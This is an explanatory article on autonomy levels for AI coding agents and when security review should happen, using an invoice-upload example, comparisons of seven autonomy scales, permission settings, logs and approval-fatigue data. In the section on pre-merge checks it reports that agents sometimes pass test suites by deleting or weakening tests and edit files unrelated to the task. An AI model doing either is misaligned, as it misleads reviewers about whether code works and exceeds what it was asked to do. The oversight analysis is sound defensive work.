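# Autonomy levels for AI coding agents and the timing of security review

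## Coding agents and the points where their code can be checked

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and carry a software task through several steps. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes how agents developed from simpler assistants. Autocomplete tools predicted the next few words or the next line of code, and the developer accepted or ignored each suggestion. Later assistants wrote whole functions on request, which the developer checked and fitted in. An agent takes on an entire feature or bug report, plans the work, writes the code, runs the tests and submits the result. The developer sets goals and permissions and reviews the result. By late June 2025, five such agents had proposed 456,535 sets of changes on the code-hosting service GitHub.

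OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, describes agents in 2026 that install packages, use the network and push code on their own. It also describes many developers who let them do so without confirming each step. Software teams already check code for security flaws at several points between the first request and the release. What a check can find at each point determines which checks should move earlier as agents act more independently, and which are more useful late.

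### One change, from request to release

Suppose a company runs a web service that stores invoices for its customers, and a developer asks an agent to let customers upload files. The developer types this request into a harness, the software around the model. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its own coding agent, distinguishes the model, which does the reasoning, from the harness, which supplies the tools and runs them. The model cannot open or change a file by itself, so it produces a tool call, a structured request such as "open this file" or "run the tests". The harness executes the call and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next call.

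To build the upload feature, the agent might search for the code that handles invoices, read how the service stores them, write a new upload handler, run the tests, read a failure and edit again. This can take dozens of calls. Throughout, the model also has the contents of an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The team keeps this text file in the repository (the project's store of code) and uses it to record conventions it wants every session to follow.

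Action approval is the consent that some tool calls need before they run, and either a person or a program can give it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer must approve every file edit and shell command. In Auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Terminal sessions now start in Auto mode.

Approving an agent's actions is different from reviewing its code. The approver decides whether the agent may do something at that moment, such as delete a folder or contact an outside server, while the reviewer decides whether the code is fit to use. A developer who approves sixty harmless commands can still end up with a dangerous upload handler. An agent can also copy a password to a public website while writing flawless code, and reading the code would not reveal the leak. The two jobs overlap in Manual mode, where the person who approves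 an edit also sees the new lines, though only a fragment at a time.

When the agent has finished its work on the feature, it opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the main codebase. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a reviewer can see the changed lines, the discussion, the history and the results of automatic checks there. Continuous integration (CI) runs those checks by building the software and running tests and scans on each proposed change. The merge adds the change to the main codebase. If a team protects its main branch, GitHub blocks the merge until the required checks pass and the required reviewers approve. The company then releases the new version, and customers start uploading.

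### Two flaws in the upload feature

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to read, alter or disable something without authorization. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) distinguishes it from a weakness, which is a general type of defect. A vulnerability is a specific instance of a weakness, and the upload handler has two vulnerabilities.

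The first weakness is in how the handler saves files. It appends the uploaded file's name to a folder path, so `march.pdf` is saved as `/srv/uploads/march.pdf`. If an attacker uploads a file named `../app/server.py`, the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the handler saves the file as `/srv/app/server.py` and overwrites part of the program. This is called path traversal. *CWE-22*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, includes an upload handler with almost exactly this fault.

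Static analysis, which examines source code for faults without running it, is good at finding path traversal. Hermann and colleagues surveyed 246 static analyzers from the research literature and found that 169 use data-flow analysis, mostly to trace untrusted data. Such a tool marks where outside data enters the program (sources) and which operations could do harm with it (sinks), then follows each value through the code. Here the source is the submitted file name and the sink is the instruction that writes to disk. If a value can get from source to sink without being validated or cleaned, the tool raises an alert, a warning tied to a rule and a line of code. MITRE rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis against path traversal as "High", but notes that teams may need to tune out alerts about paths that only an administrator can set.

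The second flaw is in how the feature returns files. Each file has a number, and the handler checks that the person requesting a file has logged in, but not that the file belongs to them. Any customer can therefore read another's invoices by trying other numbers. MITRE's *CWE-862* covers this type of flaw, called missing authorization, and gives the example of a bulletin board that verifies a user's password and then shows that user anybody's private messages.

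An analyzer that looks for dangerous data flows has no flow to detect here, because the fault is a missing line of code. Whether that line is needed depends on what the company wants; the same code would be correct in a public photo gallery. MITRE rates automated static analysis only "Limited" for this weakness. Tools recognise commonly used authorization libraries but have difficulty with a team's custom scheme, and a tool that looks for missing checks can raise false alerts on pages meant for everybody. OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools* also lists authentication problems, misuse of cryptography and configuration settings stored outside the code among the things such tools often miss. Its catalogue includes newer scanners that use AI models, and the descriptions of two, Almanax and Corgea, advertise detection of broken authentication and faults in business logic. OWASP does not endorse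 the products it lists, so those descriptions are weak evidence of how often the scanners succeed.

### The five checking points

Between the request and the running service, a team can check the upload feature at five points.

| Point | Who or what checks | What there is to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent writes | The developer or a security specialist | The purpose of the feature and the agent's plan |
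| While it writes | Programs that the harness or the agent runs | Individual files, with other parts perhaps still missing |
| At hand-over | Scanners and tests, with the agent on hand to make repairs | The whole change as the agent believes it should be |
| Before merge | CI and reviewers other than the agent | The proposed change against the rest of the codebase |
| After release | Scanners, security testers and monitoring | The running service with its real settings |

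The missing permission check is easy to prevent before any code exists. The developer knows that invoices are private, which the code itself cannot show, and can write in the request that "only a file's owner may read or replace it". MITRE traces missing authorization partly to omissions at the design stage, and rates design review "High" for detecting it. General rules also help prevent path traversal. OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* recommends replacing the customer's file name with one that the application generates, which removes the attacker's route. The team can put such rules in the instruction file, or ask the agent for a plan and read it before the agent edits anything. The agent may still not follow the rules. Anyone who can change the instruction file can also affect all later code, so OWASP recommends reviewing changes to it as strictly as changes to the CI setup.

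While the agent writes, a team can attach a scanner to a hook, a program that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as after each file edit. Anthropic stresses that hooks do not depend on the model deciding to run them. A scan on each edit could flag the path traversal as soon as the agent saves the handler. But if the file name enters in one file and the code that writes to disk belongs in another that the agent has not yet created, the scanner has no complete path to trace. Some tools would miss the flaw even after the second file exists, since 53 of the analyzers in Hermann and colleagues' survey follow data only within a single procedure.

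GitHub runs security checks at hand-over, when the agent treats its work as finished. According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), the platform scans the agent's code with CodeQL, its static analyzer, compares new dependencies (the outside packages that the code uses) with a database of known vulnerabilities, and searches for passwords and keys left in the code. The agent then tries to fix any problems found before it finalizes the pull request. These checks are on by default for GitHub's own Copilot agent and for others such as Claude and Codex. Administrators can switch individual checks off, for instance where CodeQL takes a long time, as GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) explains. GitHub credits the checks with stopping "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025, but that figure is hard to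 interpret without knowing how many changes were scanned or how many flaws were missed. In the invoice service, the checks would probably catch the path traversal but miss the permission flaw.

GitHub's arrangement is an example of shift left, the practice of moving a check to an earlier stage of development. The name comes from diagrams that show development running from left to right, ending with release. Code scanning can run on an open pull request, and GitHub now also runs it inside the agent's own workflow, so the agent gets the alert before a reviewer gets the code. OWASP gives the usual argument for this, that early feedback saves time and effort compared with finding the flaw later.

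Checks made before merge no longer depend on the agent, which matters particularly for tests. OWASP warns that agents sometimes get a test suite to pass by deleting a failing test or weakening its assertions, so tests from the same agent that wrote the code give no independent assurance. A human reviewer can also ask who should see these invoices and notice that the handler doesn't enforce the answer. OWASP advises teams to require a person's approval for every merge of AI-written code, and to have reviewers read every file in the change, because agents often edit files unrelated to the task. Reviewers' time limits how much they can check. Li and colleagues found one developer who submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, compared with 176 without an agent over three years.

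After release, testers can attack the live service. A penetration tester, who simulates a real attack, could log in as one customer, ask for another's file and discover the missing permission check in minutes. Hermann and colleagues note that this kind of testing is slow and expensive, depends heavily on the tester's skill and can overlook simple faults that an automatic tool would catch. Teams can run some of the same tests earlier, on a private copy of the service. Other vulnerabilities come to light only with time, such as one that somebody discovers next month in a package the upload feature already uses. A flaw that passes every check and reaches the released software is called an escaped vulnerability. If the missing permission check escapes, strangers may read customers' invoices before anyone repairs it. Agents can also help with repairs. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning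 alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that takes an alert, proposes a fix, reruns the original analysis to confirm that the alert has gone and opens a new pull request.

### Autonomy, capability and range of tools

How much a team needs from each checking point depends on how independently the agent works. This autonomy is easy to confuse with capability, which is how well the agent performs its tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, and several published scales now grade it. The agent's range of tools, which the paper discusses as "agency", determines what it can affect.

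An agent can rate high on any one of autonomy, capability and range of tools while rating low on the other two. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator and runs all day unsupervised in the background. It has a lot of autonomy but limited capability and a narrow range of tools. A first-rate model has few tools and little autonomy if it can only read code and must consult the developer before every step. A weak model with access to the command line, the network and the company's servers has a wide range of tools, but little autonomy if a person must approve each command.

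At the invoice company, a better model would make the agent more capable but not more autonomous. Access to the customer database would expand its tools. Switching from Manual to Auto mode, with the same model and tools, would make it more autonomous because the developer would no longer have to be present, even though a classifier would still examine most of its actions.

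## Choosing a scale of autonomy

Switching the invoice company's agent from Manual to Auto mode makes it more autonomous, but how much more depends on the scale. By July 2026 at least seven scales for AI coding were in circulation. They start and end at different numbers and, more importantly, measure different things: the developer's role, the breadth of the job, the number of agents or the risk of the task. A team can apply one correctly and still not know from the result whether anybody reads the code.

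### Undersea vehicles, cars and code

The idea of grading automation comes from work on remotely controlled machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. They range from a person making every decision to the computer doing the whole job and deciding whether to tell anyone. The middle levels differ in how consent works. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it announces its next action and proceeds unless the person stops it.

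Autonomy levels became famous through cars, for which SAE International, the automotive engineers' society, published six levels of driving automation in 2014. According to the technology magazine New Atlas, the US road safety agency NHTSA replaced its own 2013 classification with SAE's in 2016. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists Levels 1 to 5 as driver assistance, partial, conditional, high and full driving automation. SAE's summary, *Automated Driving*, puts the main break between Level 2, where the human still does part of the driving, and Level 3, where the system does all of it. A Level 3 driver must still be available to take over on request, as NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* explains, whereas at Level 4 the person is only a passenger, but the system works only within a limited service area.

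*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to programming. It grades AI systems by how broad an instruction they can carry out, from completing the next few characters to taking ongoing responsibility for all of a company's systems.

| Level | What the AI system does | Parallel on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual coding | Nothing; a person types everything | The human does all the driving |
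| 1. Token assistance | Predicts the next bit of text as the developer edits | A single aid, such as cruise control |
| 2. Task-agentic | Turns a description of one change, such as a function, into a block of code | The car steers and controls speed under constant supervision |
| 3. Goal-agentic | Turns a technical goal, such as "add a caching layer", into a plan and carries it out | The car drives itself in some conditions, with a driver ready to intervene |
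| 4. Specialized domain autonomy | Turns a broad mandate in one field, such as keeping a payment service reliable, into a list of goals | The car needs no driver within a limited area |
| 5. General domain autonomy | Does the same in any field, including unfamiliar ones | The car can go anywhere |

The paper describes Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin as attempts at Level 3, and treats Level 5 as purely conceptual. An agent's level on this scale depends largely on its capability. Hassan and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to formulate goals independently, whereas Feng and colleagues define it by the user's involvement. If the invoice company's developer went back to approving every edit by hand, the agent would become less autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition but stay at Level 3 on the driving-style scale.

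### Scales that grade the developer's involvement

Feng and colleagues define five levels by what is left for the user to do. Applied to the upload feature, they work like this:

- **Level 1, operator.** The developer plans the feature and writes it, and the agent helps when asked. It may suggest an action, but it carries nothing out until the developer agrees.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** Both of them plan and both write code. The developer can edit the agent's plan directly, keep the permission rules for themselves and take over the agent's part at any time.
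- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and comes back with questions. The developer can comment, pause the work or ask for changes, but may have no way of editing the output directly.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the developer only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it needs a password or a signature on a consequential action. It displays its plan without asking for comments.
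- **Level 5, observer.** The developer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is easy to miss but matters a good deal for security. A Level 3 agent might ask who should be able to open an uploaded file. A Level 4 agent would choose a rule, build it and ask for a yes or no. The developer at the invoice company knows that only a file's owner should see it, and is more likely to say so when asked the open question than when asked to confirm a rule. Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of Level 4. They also define a user as a human or another AI system, so an approver on their scale need not be a person.

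Swarmia, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, published a scale that is closer to everyday practice. *Five levels of AI coding agent autonomy* (Holkeri, 2026) grades agents by how much work they do before returning for feedback. At Level 1, the agent makes suggestions within a single file. At Level 2, it edits several files while the developer steers the conversation and accepts or rejects edits along the way. At Level 3, the developer hands off a task and comes back to a pull request; Holkeri's rule of thumb is whether you could get one made from your phone without opening a laptop. At Level 4, the agent picks its own tasks from a backlog or a standing objective. At Level 5, the "agentic avalanche", a coordinating agent divides a large goal among many other agents.

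The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 1 to 3 measure the amount of work between check-ins, but Level 4 depends on who starts the work and Level 5 on how many agents share it. None of these criteria determines who approves the result. Holkeri's main example of Level 4 is FlakyGuard, a system at Uber that repairs unreliable tests without waiting for anyone to assign them. Over six months it received 1,115 such tests, reproduced the fault in 798 and wrote fixes for 380. Of those fixes, 197 entered the codebase, each with a developer's approval. This Level 4 agent was therefore subject to the same human check as a Level 3 agent.

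Dan Shapiro's ladder, published in January 2026 and also modelled on the driving levels, centres on how much of the code people read. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) summarizes its six steps. Level 0 is autocomplete and pasted snippets. At Level 1, an "intern" writes unimportant pieces under full review, and at Level 2, a person still checks every line written by a "junior developer". At Level 3, the AI writes most of the code and the human becomes a full-time reviewer. At Level 4, the human works on specifications and plans, and at Level 5, the "dark software factory", nobody looks at the code. Willison saw a demonstration by a Level 5 team, later identified as StrongDM's, which put its effort into tests, tools and simulations of connected systems. He found the results convincing and noted that some team members had over twenty years' experience with high-reliability software. These are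 reasons to take the arrangement seriously, but a demonstration cannot establish how many vulnerabilities got through.

### Scales that count agents or weigh the task

Steve Yegge's scale has eight levels, based on the tools a developer uses. O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code* explains that the first four cover increasingly heavy use of AI inside a code editor and the last four cover agents. At Level 5, the developer stops using the editor and works with one agent at the command line. Higher levels involve more agents, and at Level 8 developers build their own software to coordinate them.

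In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) objects that a ladder of this kind mixes up how far to let one agent go with how well a person can coordinate many. Osmani's scale puts these on separate axes, called "agency" and "orchestration". A low-agency agent suggests something and waits, while a high-agency one tries different approaches until it reaches a goal. Orchestration ranges from a single agent, through several isolated ones, to a system that takes work from a queue and calls a person only when something fails.

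Osmani then stacks the two axes into six levels:

- **Level 0, assist:** the agent makes suggestions.
- **Level 1, supervised action:** it asks before doing anything consequential.
- **Level 2, scoped task delegation:** it takes a bounded task with an agreed definition of "done" and returns evidence such as passing tests.
- **Level 3, goal-driven autonomy:** it keeps working until it meets a measurable condition.
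- **Level 4, parallel delegation:** several agents work on separate slices of a task.
- **Level 5, managed-by-exception orchestration:** a manager agent assigns the work, checks it and escalates what it cannot resolve.

Combining the number of agents and their autonomy into a single scale brings back some of the original confusion. A developer who runs a dozen agents but coordinates every dependency by hand, a habit Osmani mocks as "fleet cosplay", has many agents with very little autonomy. Two separate ratings describe that developer better than any single level.

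PostHog, which makes product analytics software, assigns autonomy levels to tasks. In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, Yoon (2026) bases the level on whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. Level 0 is for work that is hard to check and hard to undo, and the agent only assists. Level 1 keeps a human in the loop for work that is hard to check but easy to undo. Level 2 is for work that is easy to check but hard to undo, so the agent does the job and a final safety check takes place before the merge. Level 3, "self-driving mode", is only for work that is easy to check and easy to undo.

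Two projects at PostHog gave agents different amounts of autonomy. One engineer had to change an assumption built into every feature flag, the switches that turn parts of a product on or off for particular customers. No simple search could find all the places that relied on it, and a mistake would have affected live customers, so the engineer did the core migration by hand and gave agents the routine job of copying the new logic into libraries for other programming languages. Another engineer had an agent rewrite the program that interprets database queries, and barely read the code because a machine could check the new version's output. The company then ran the new program in the background on live traffic and switched over in stages. The "final safety check" at Level 2 therefore doesn't have to be a person reading code.

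The right level of autonomy depends mostly on the task, but also on the model. Yoon holds that it depends only on the task, yet suggests raising some tasks' levels by having language models judge work that once needed human taste, and predicts that better models will be able to judge more of it. A better model can therefore make a hard-to-check task easy to check.

### One arrangement on seven scales

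In the upload feature example, a developer turns on Auto mode and asks one command-line agent to build the feature. The agent edits the files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which a developer reads and merges.

| Scale | What it grades | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 4 (of 1–5) | The developer signs off one consequential action, the merge |
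| Hassan and colleagues | Breadth of the instruction | 3 (of 0–5) | The agent turns a technical goal into a plan and carries it out |
| Holkeri | Work done before returning for feedback | 3 (of 1–5) | The developer hands off a task and gets back a pull request |
| Osmani | How far one agent goes, and how many run | 2 (of 0–5) | One agent does a bounded task and returns test results |
| Yoon | Ease of checking and undoing | 2 (of 0–3) | Tests can check the code, and a gate protects the merge |
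| Shapiro, in Willison's summary | The developer's job | 3 (of 0–5) | The AI writes the code and the developer reviews it |
| Yegge, as O'Reilly describes the ladder | Tools and number of agents | 5 (of 1–8) | One agent works outside the editor |

Several of these placements are debatable. If the developer leaves review comments and the agent revises the code, the developer is acting as a consultant, which is Level 3 for Feng and colleagues. A reviewer who checks every line might fit Shapiro's Level 2 better. Grafham's notes on Shapiro's ladder, *Five Levels of AI Programming*, support Level 3, which they describe as the point where the model submits pull requests and the developer approves or rejects them.

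The placement on PostHog's scale is the least certain, because two competent developers could disagree by two levels if one had functionality in mind and the other had security. Tests can easily confirm that an uploaded file arrives and opens again, so the task looks easy to check, which puts it at Level 2. But tests will not reveal that any customer can open anyone's file unless somebody thought to test for it, so the security of the task is hard to check. A leak is also hard to undo, since the company cannot take back invoices that strangers have already read, and the task therefore drops to Level 0.

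Now suppose the company stops reading these pull requests and lets CI merge any change that passes its tests. This may be the biggest change it could make for security, yet the agent's level stays the same on most of the scales. The agent remains at Level 3 for Hassan and colleagues because its instruction is no broader, and at Holkeri's Level 3 and Osmani's Level 2 because it still handles one assigned task. It also remains at 5 on Yegge's ladder. For Feng and colleagues, it stays at Level 4 as long as it can stop to ask for a missing password, and reaches Level 5 only if the developer loses every control but the off-switch. Yoon's scale grades the task, which has not changed, although the company may now be exceeding the level that the task allows. Shapiro's ladder is the only one on which the agent's level reliably changes, rising from 3 to at least 4.

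### Objections to levels

Osmani's complaint that one number conceals two questions may understate the problem. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys how researchers evaluate agents and treats autonomy as one of five dimensions, alongside interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. It also finds that "agent" has no standard definition. The coding scales also define "agency" differently. Hassan and colleagues use it to mean the capacity to carry out a plan for a given goal, Feng and colleagues the capacity to act intentionally, and Osmani the distance one agent can go alone. Two teams that both report "Level 3, high agency" may therefore mean very different things.

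The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy altogether. A task force of the board had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels and found them of little help to designers. It thought the levels drew attention to the computer and away from how people and computers work together. It also thought they implied that a drone operates at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and people may control some while the computer handles others, so a system can be at more than one level at the same time.

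The task force wanted designers to state which functions belong to the person and which to the computer, to let that division change during a mission, and to set out the trade-offs openly. One of its examples was the Predator drone, whose growing volume of data required 30% more analysts to sort through it. Only 5% of that data reached soldiers on the ground. The automation had moved human work to data analysis, as coding agents move it to code review when they produce pull requests faster than anyone can read them.

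This advice rests on expert judgment about military drones. The task force did not compare projects that used levels with projects that didn't. But its point about simultaneous levels doesn't depend on such a comparison, and it applies directly to the upload feature. While the agent edits files, the developer is close to an observer. When the agent tries to contact an outside server, a classifier decides whether to allow it. At the merge, the developer is an approver. A single number for the session would leave out at least one of these arrangements.

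The comparison with driving is imperfect because crashes are permanent. A Level 3 driver has to take over in time to prevent a collision, whereas the reviewer of a pull request can come back tomorrow and discard the whole branch, losing only the agent's work. This is presumably why Osmani and Yoon both make reversibility a main criterion, while the driving levels do not include it. The comparison fits better once the software is live, because a team can restore the old code within minutes but cannot recall leaked data. Nor can it recall anything the agent sent to an outside server while working.

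*NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, written by a long-standing critic of defining a car by the human's role, argues that the levels encouraged an attitude to Level 2 systems that played a small part in fatal Tesla crashes. Whether or not that is right about cars, a label such as "approver" can mislead a software team, because it describes what a person is supposed to do and stays in place after they have stopped doing it.

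### Replies, and grading by task

Some of these faults come from how people use levels. The Defense Science Board's task force traced many military roadmaps to popular versions of Sheridan's work, and thought they misread it. The original levels described the state of an interaction at a given moment, but planners had turned them into stages of development. SAE's levels apply to the automated feature in use at the time rather than to the car as a whole, so the same car can operate at different levels on one trip. *Automated Driving* says the levels are descriptive and imply no order in which products should reach the market. Holkeri similarly compares choosing a level for coding to staffing, where the best level is the one that suits the job and a higher one can be a mistake.

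SAE's defenders also make a more modest case. In an interview in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a spokesperson for the standard conceded that it was a convention that could have been different, but pointed out that critics needed its vocabulary even to have the argument. The spokesperson also insisted that "Level 2-Plus" does not exist. Conventions can also improve. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary review, recounts that the standard began as common terminology and expanded to recognize the human roles in automated driving. This defence works less well for coding agents because seven scales compete and no body has SAE's standing to settle what "Level 3" means, so a number carries almost no information without the name of its scale.

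Grading the task instead of the tool answers more of the objections. It allows one agent to work at several levels on the same day, and it accounts for whether the work can be undone. It also makes teams less tempted to treat a high autonomy level as an achievement, which Osmani lists as a common mistake. In Osmani's example, rewriting part of a payment engine can support more autonomy than automating some documentation, even though it sounds riskier. This is the case if strong tests and reviewing agents cover the payment code, the team can roll it back cleanly, and the documentation has no authoritative source to check against.

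Grading by task has two limits. It sets only the maximum autonomy a task can justify, and a team can exceed that maximum without noticing. It also depends on judging correctly whether the work is easy to check, and the upload feature shows how easily good functional tests can lead a team to misjudge this. Teams that grade by task should judge separately how easy it is to check that the feature works and that an attacker can't abuse it, then use the lower of the two resulting autonomy levels.

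### A procedure for choosing

1. **Write down the decision that the level will control.** "How advanced are we?" leads to a different scale from "Which agent changes may merge before a person has read them?" Only the second has any bearing on security review.
2. **Test candidate scales against that decision.** Imagine the change that would worry a security specialist most, such as dropping human review before merge, and see whether the level moves. If it doesn't, the scale grades something else.
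3. **Assign levels to kinds of change.** Edits to login code and edits to a help page can have different levels even when the same agent makes both.
4. **Spell out each level.** State who sees the code, when they see it and how much of it they see.
5. **Try the definitions on past work.** Osmani suggests going back over the last ten tasks done with an agent and recording, among other things, the level, the risk, the ease of undoing the work, the evidence and the review time. Two people should do this separately, because any disagreement between them exposes loose wording before it matters.

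The five roles of Feng and colleagues are the best starting point for security review because each comes with specific controls that a team can check for. The team can then use Yoon's two questions to set an upper limit on the role for each kind of change. Neither scale covers step 4, so the team has to add that itself.

The word "reviewer" is not specific enough to define who reviews the code. Osmani describes an option in Codex that passes approvals to a separate agent, and the approver that Feng and colleagues describe can also be an AI system. A usable definition specifies whether a person reads the code, whether that person is someone other than the developer who requested it, and whether changes in sensitive areas need a reader with security knowledge. It also distinguishes approving an agent's actions from reviewing its code.

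A human may review a coding agent's work edit by edit, in the pull request, or after the merge, when a flaw may already be live. The phrase "with human oversight" covers all three cases, so it is useless as a definition of an autonomy level.

Teams most often leave out "in what volume", and none of the seven scales includes it. Volume consists of the reviewed fraction (the share of agent changes that a person examines closely before merge) and the rate at which changes arrive. In the most prolific case mentioned earlier, from Li and colleagues' data, agents wrote about 55 pull requests a day. A colleague who spent eight hours a day reviewing them would have had less than nine minutes for each. Holkeri cites a more extreme case, a project by the coding-tool company Cursor in which up to 2,000 agents wrote more than a million lines in about a week, with other agents as judges. A person who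 did no more than press the merge button on each of those changes would still technically have been an "approver".

The invoice company might define its level for the upload feature this way: "The agent may edit and test code without asking. Before merge, a developer who did not request the change reads every changed line, and a second developer reads any code that controls who can open a customer's file. Each reviewer takes at most six agent pull requests a day." Six is an initial guess, which the company can correct using its own review times. A seventh pull request waits until the next day or goes to another reviewer. If the company merges it unread, it is no longer working at the level it defined.

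## Finding the level at which an agent really works

A written definition like the invoice company's sets the declared level, the team's agreement on what an agent may do and which changes a person must read. The working level is what happens on an ordinary day, and it can change without anyone on the team deciding to change it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in Auto mode from 14 August. If a team on one of those plans had written "a developer approves every command" in July and left the default alone, a classifier would have been approving most commands by September.

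To find the level at which its agent really works, a team can check its settings, its logs and what reviewers read before merge. Settings are the easiest to collect but the weakest evidence of what people do.

### Permission and sandbox settings

Permission rules determine which tool calls run without a prompt. A sandbox, an isolated environment around the agent, limits which files and network addresses those calls can reach. Teams often share a template for both, but each developer can usually add personal rules. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code at the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run unprompted. For 5% the rule covered every command. Another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect because a Python program can delete a folder or contact a server just as easily. A quarter of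 interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

The effect of a rule also depends on the mode. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules so that commands still go through the classifier, and restores them when the developer switches to another mode. A list of rules is therefore hard to interpret without a record of each session's mode.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) presents a more systematic way to read autonomy from configuration. The researchers score an agent from the code that connects the model to its tools, without running the agent. They tested the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, rating five attributes as low, middle or high.

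| Attribute | What the rater looks up | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Whether the agent can execute code | Code execution switched off | Code execution not switched off |
| Environment | Whether the agent runs in a container, walled off from the rest of the machine | Inside one, with no browser configured | Outside one |
| Orchestration | The limit on rounds of conversation or automatic replies | One at most | No limit |
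| Human in the loop | The `human_input_mode` setting | `ALWAYS` | `NEVER` |
| Observability | Displays and logs | A display for the user | No logs |

Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen. Eight got the highest rating for actions. Seven got the highest rating for human involvement, which meant that their agents never consulted the user. One application, Composio, consistently overrode AutoGen's default of executing code inside a container, a kind of change that an inspection can catch before anything runs. The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools, which don't appear in the standard settings.

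A software team could inspect its own harness in the same way, but it should keep the attributes' scores separate. Cihon and colleagues group actions and environment under "impact", which is close to an agent's range of tools, and the other three attributes under "oversight". An average of all five scores would mix impact with oversight.

Inspection also cannot show how a user responds to prompts. An agent set to `ALWAYS` gets the lowest autonomy rating even if its user presses Enter every time without reading.

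### Logs of approvals and interruptions

Logs can at least show whether anybody was asked to approve an action. Anthropic documents how an organization can export Claude Code's tool activity from all its developers. For Cowork, another of its agent products, Anthropic lists a log entry for each permission decision, which records whether the action was accepted or rejected and whether a setting, a hook or the user decided. Codex keeps similar records. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the approval policy and sandbox mode for each session, and whether the configuration or the user decided on each action. A team can use these entries to calculate the share of actions approved automatically.

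Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of this kind to see how people's habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so people who used full automatic approval had chosen to switch the prompts off.

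Anthropic interprets the two trends together as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, and it would mean that a high automatic share overstates how far people have withdrawn. But interruptions are better evidence that people are guiding the work than that they are guarding against dangerous actions. In 32% of interruptions the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed. An interruption can also come too late, since half of all turns finish within about 45 seconds and a command that sends a password to an outside server needs only one turn.

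The agent's own behavior also affects the level at which it works. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. If a team switched to a model that asks fewer questions, its agents would become more autonomous even if no settings changed.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that within a session people usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Osmani puts people's share of the first kind at roughly 70% and Claude's share of the second at roughly 80%. In the upload feature, "let customers upload files" is a decision about what to do, and the missing permission check could easily go unnoticed among the decisions about how to do it.

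### Approval fatigue

When a person answers a prompt, the log records the answer but not how carefully they read the prompt. Approval fatigue is the decline in that care as people see more prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is little evidence of fatigue, because a careful reader would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they review commands less carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

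Anthropic obtained more direct evidence from an experiment. It had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose in an artificial environment, and people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic published the result to support its change of default, and reported in the same article that Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants more independent evidence for the company's safety claims.

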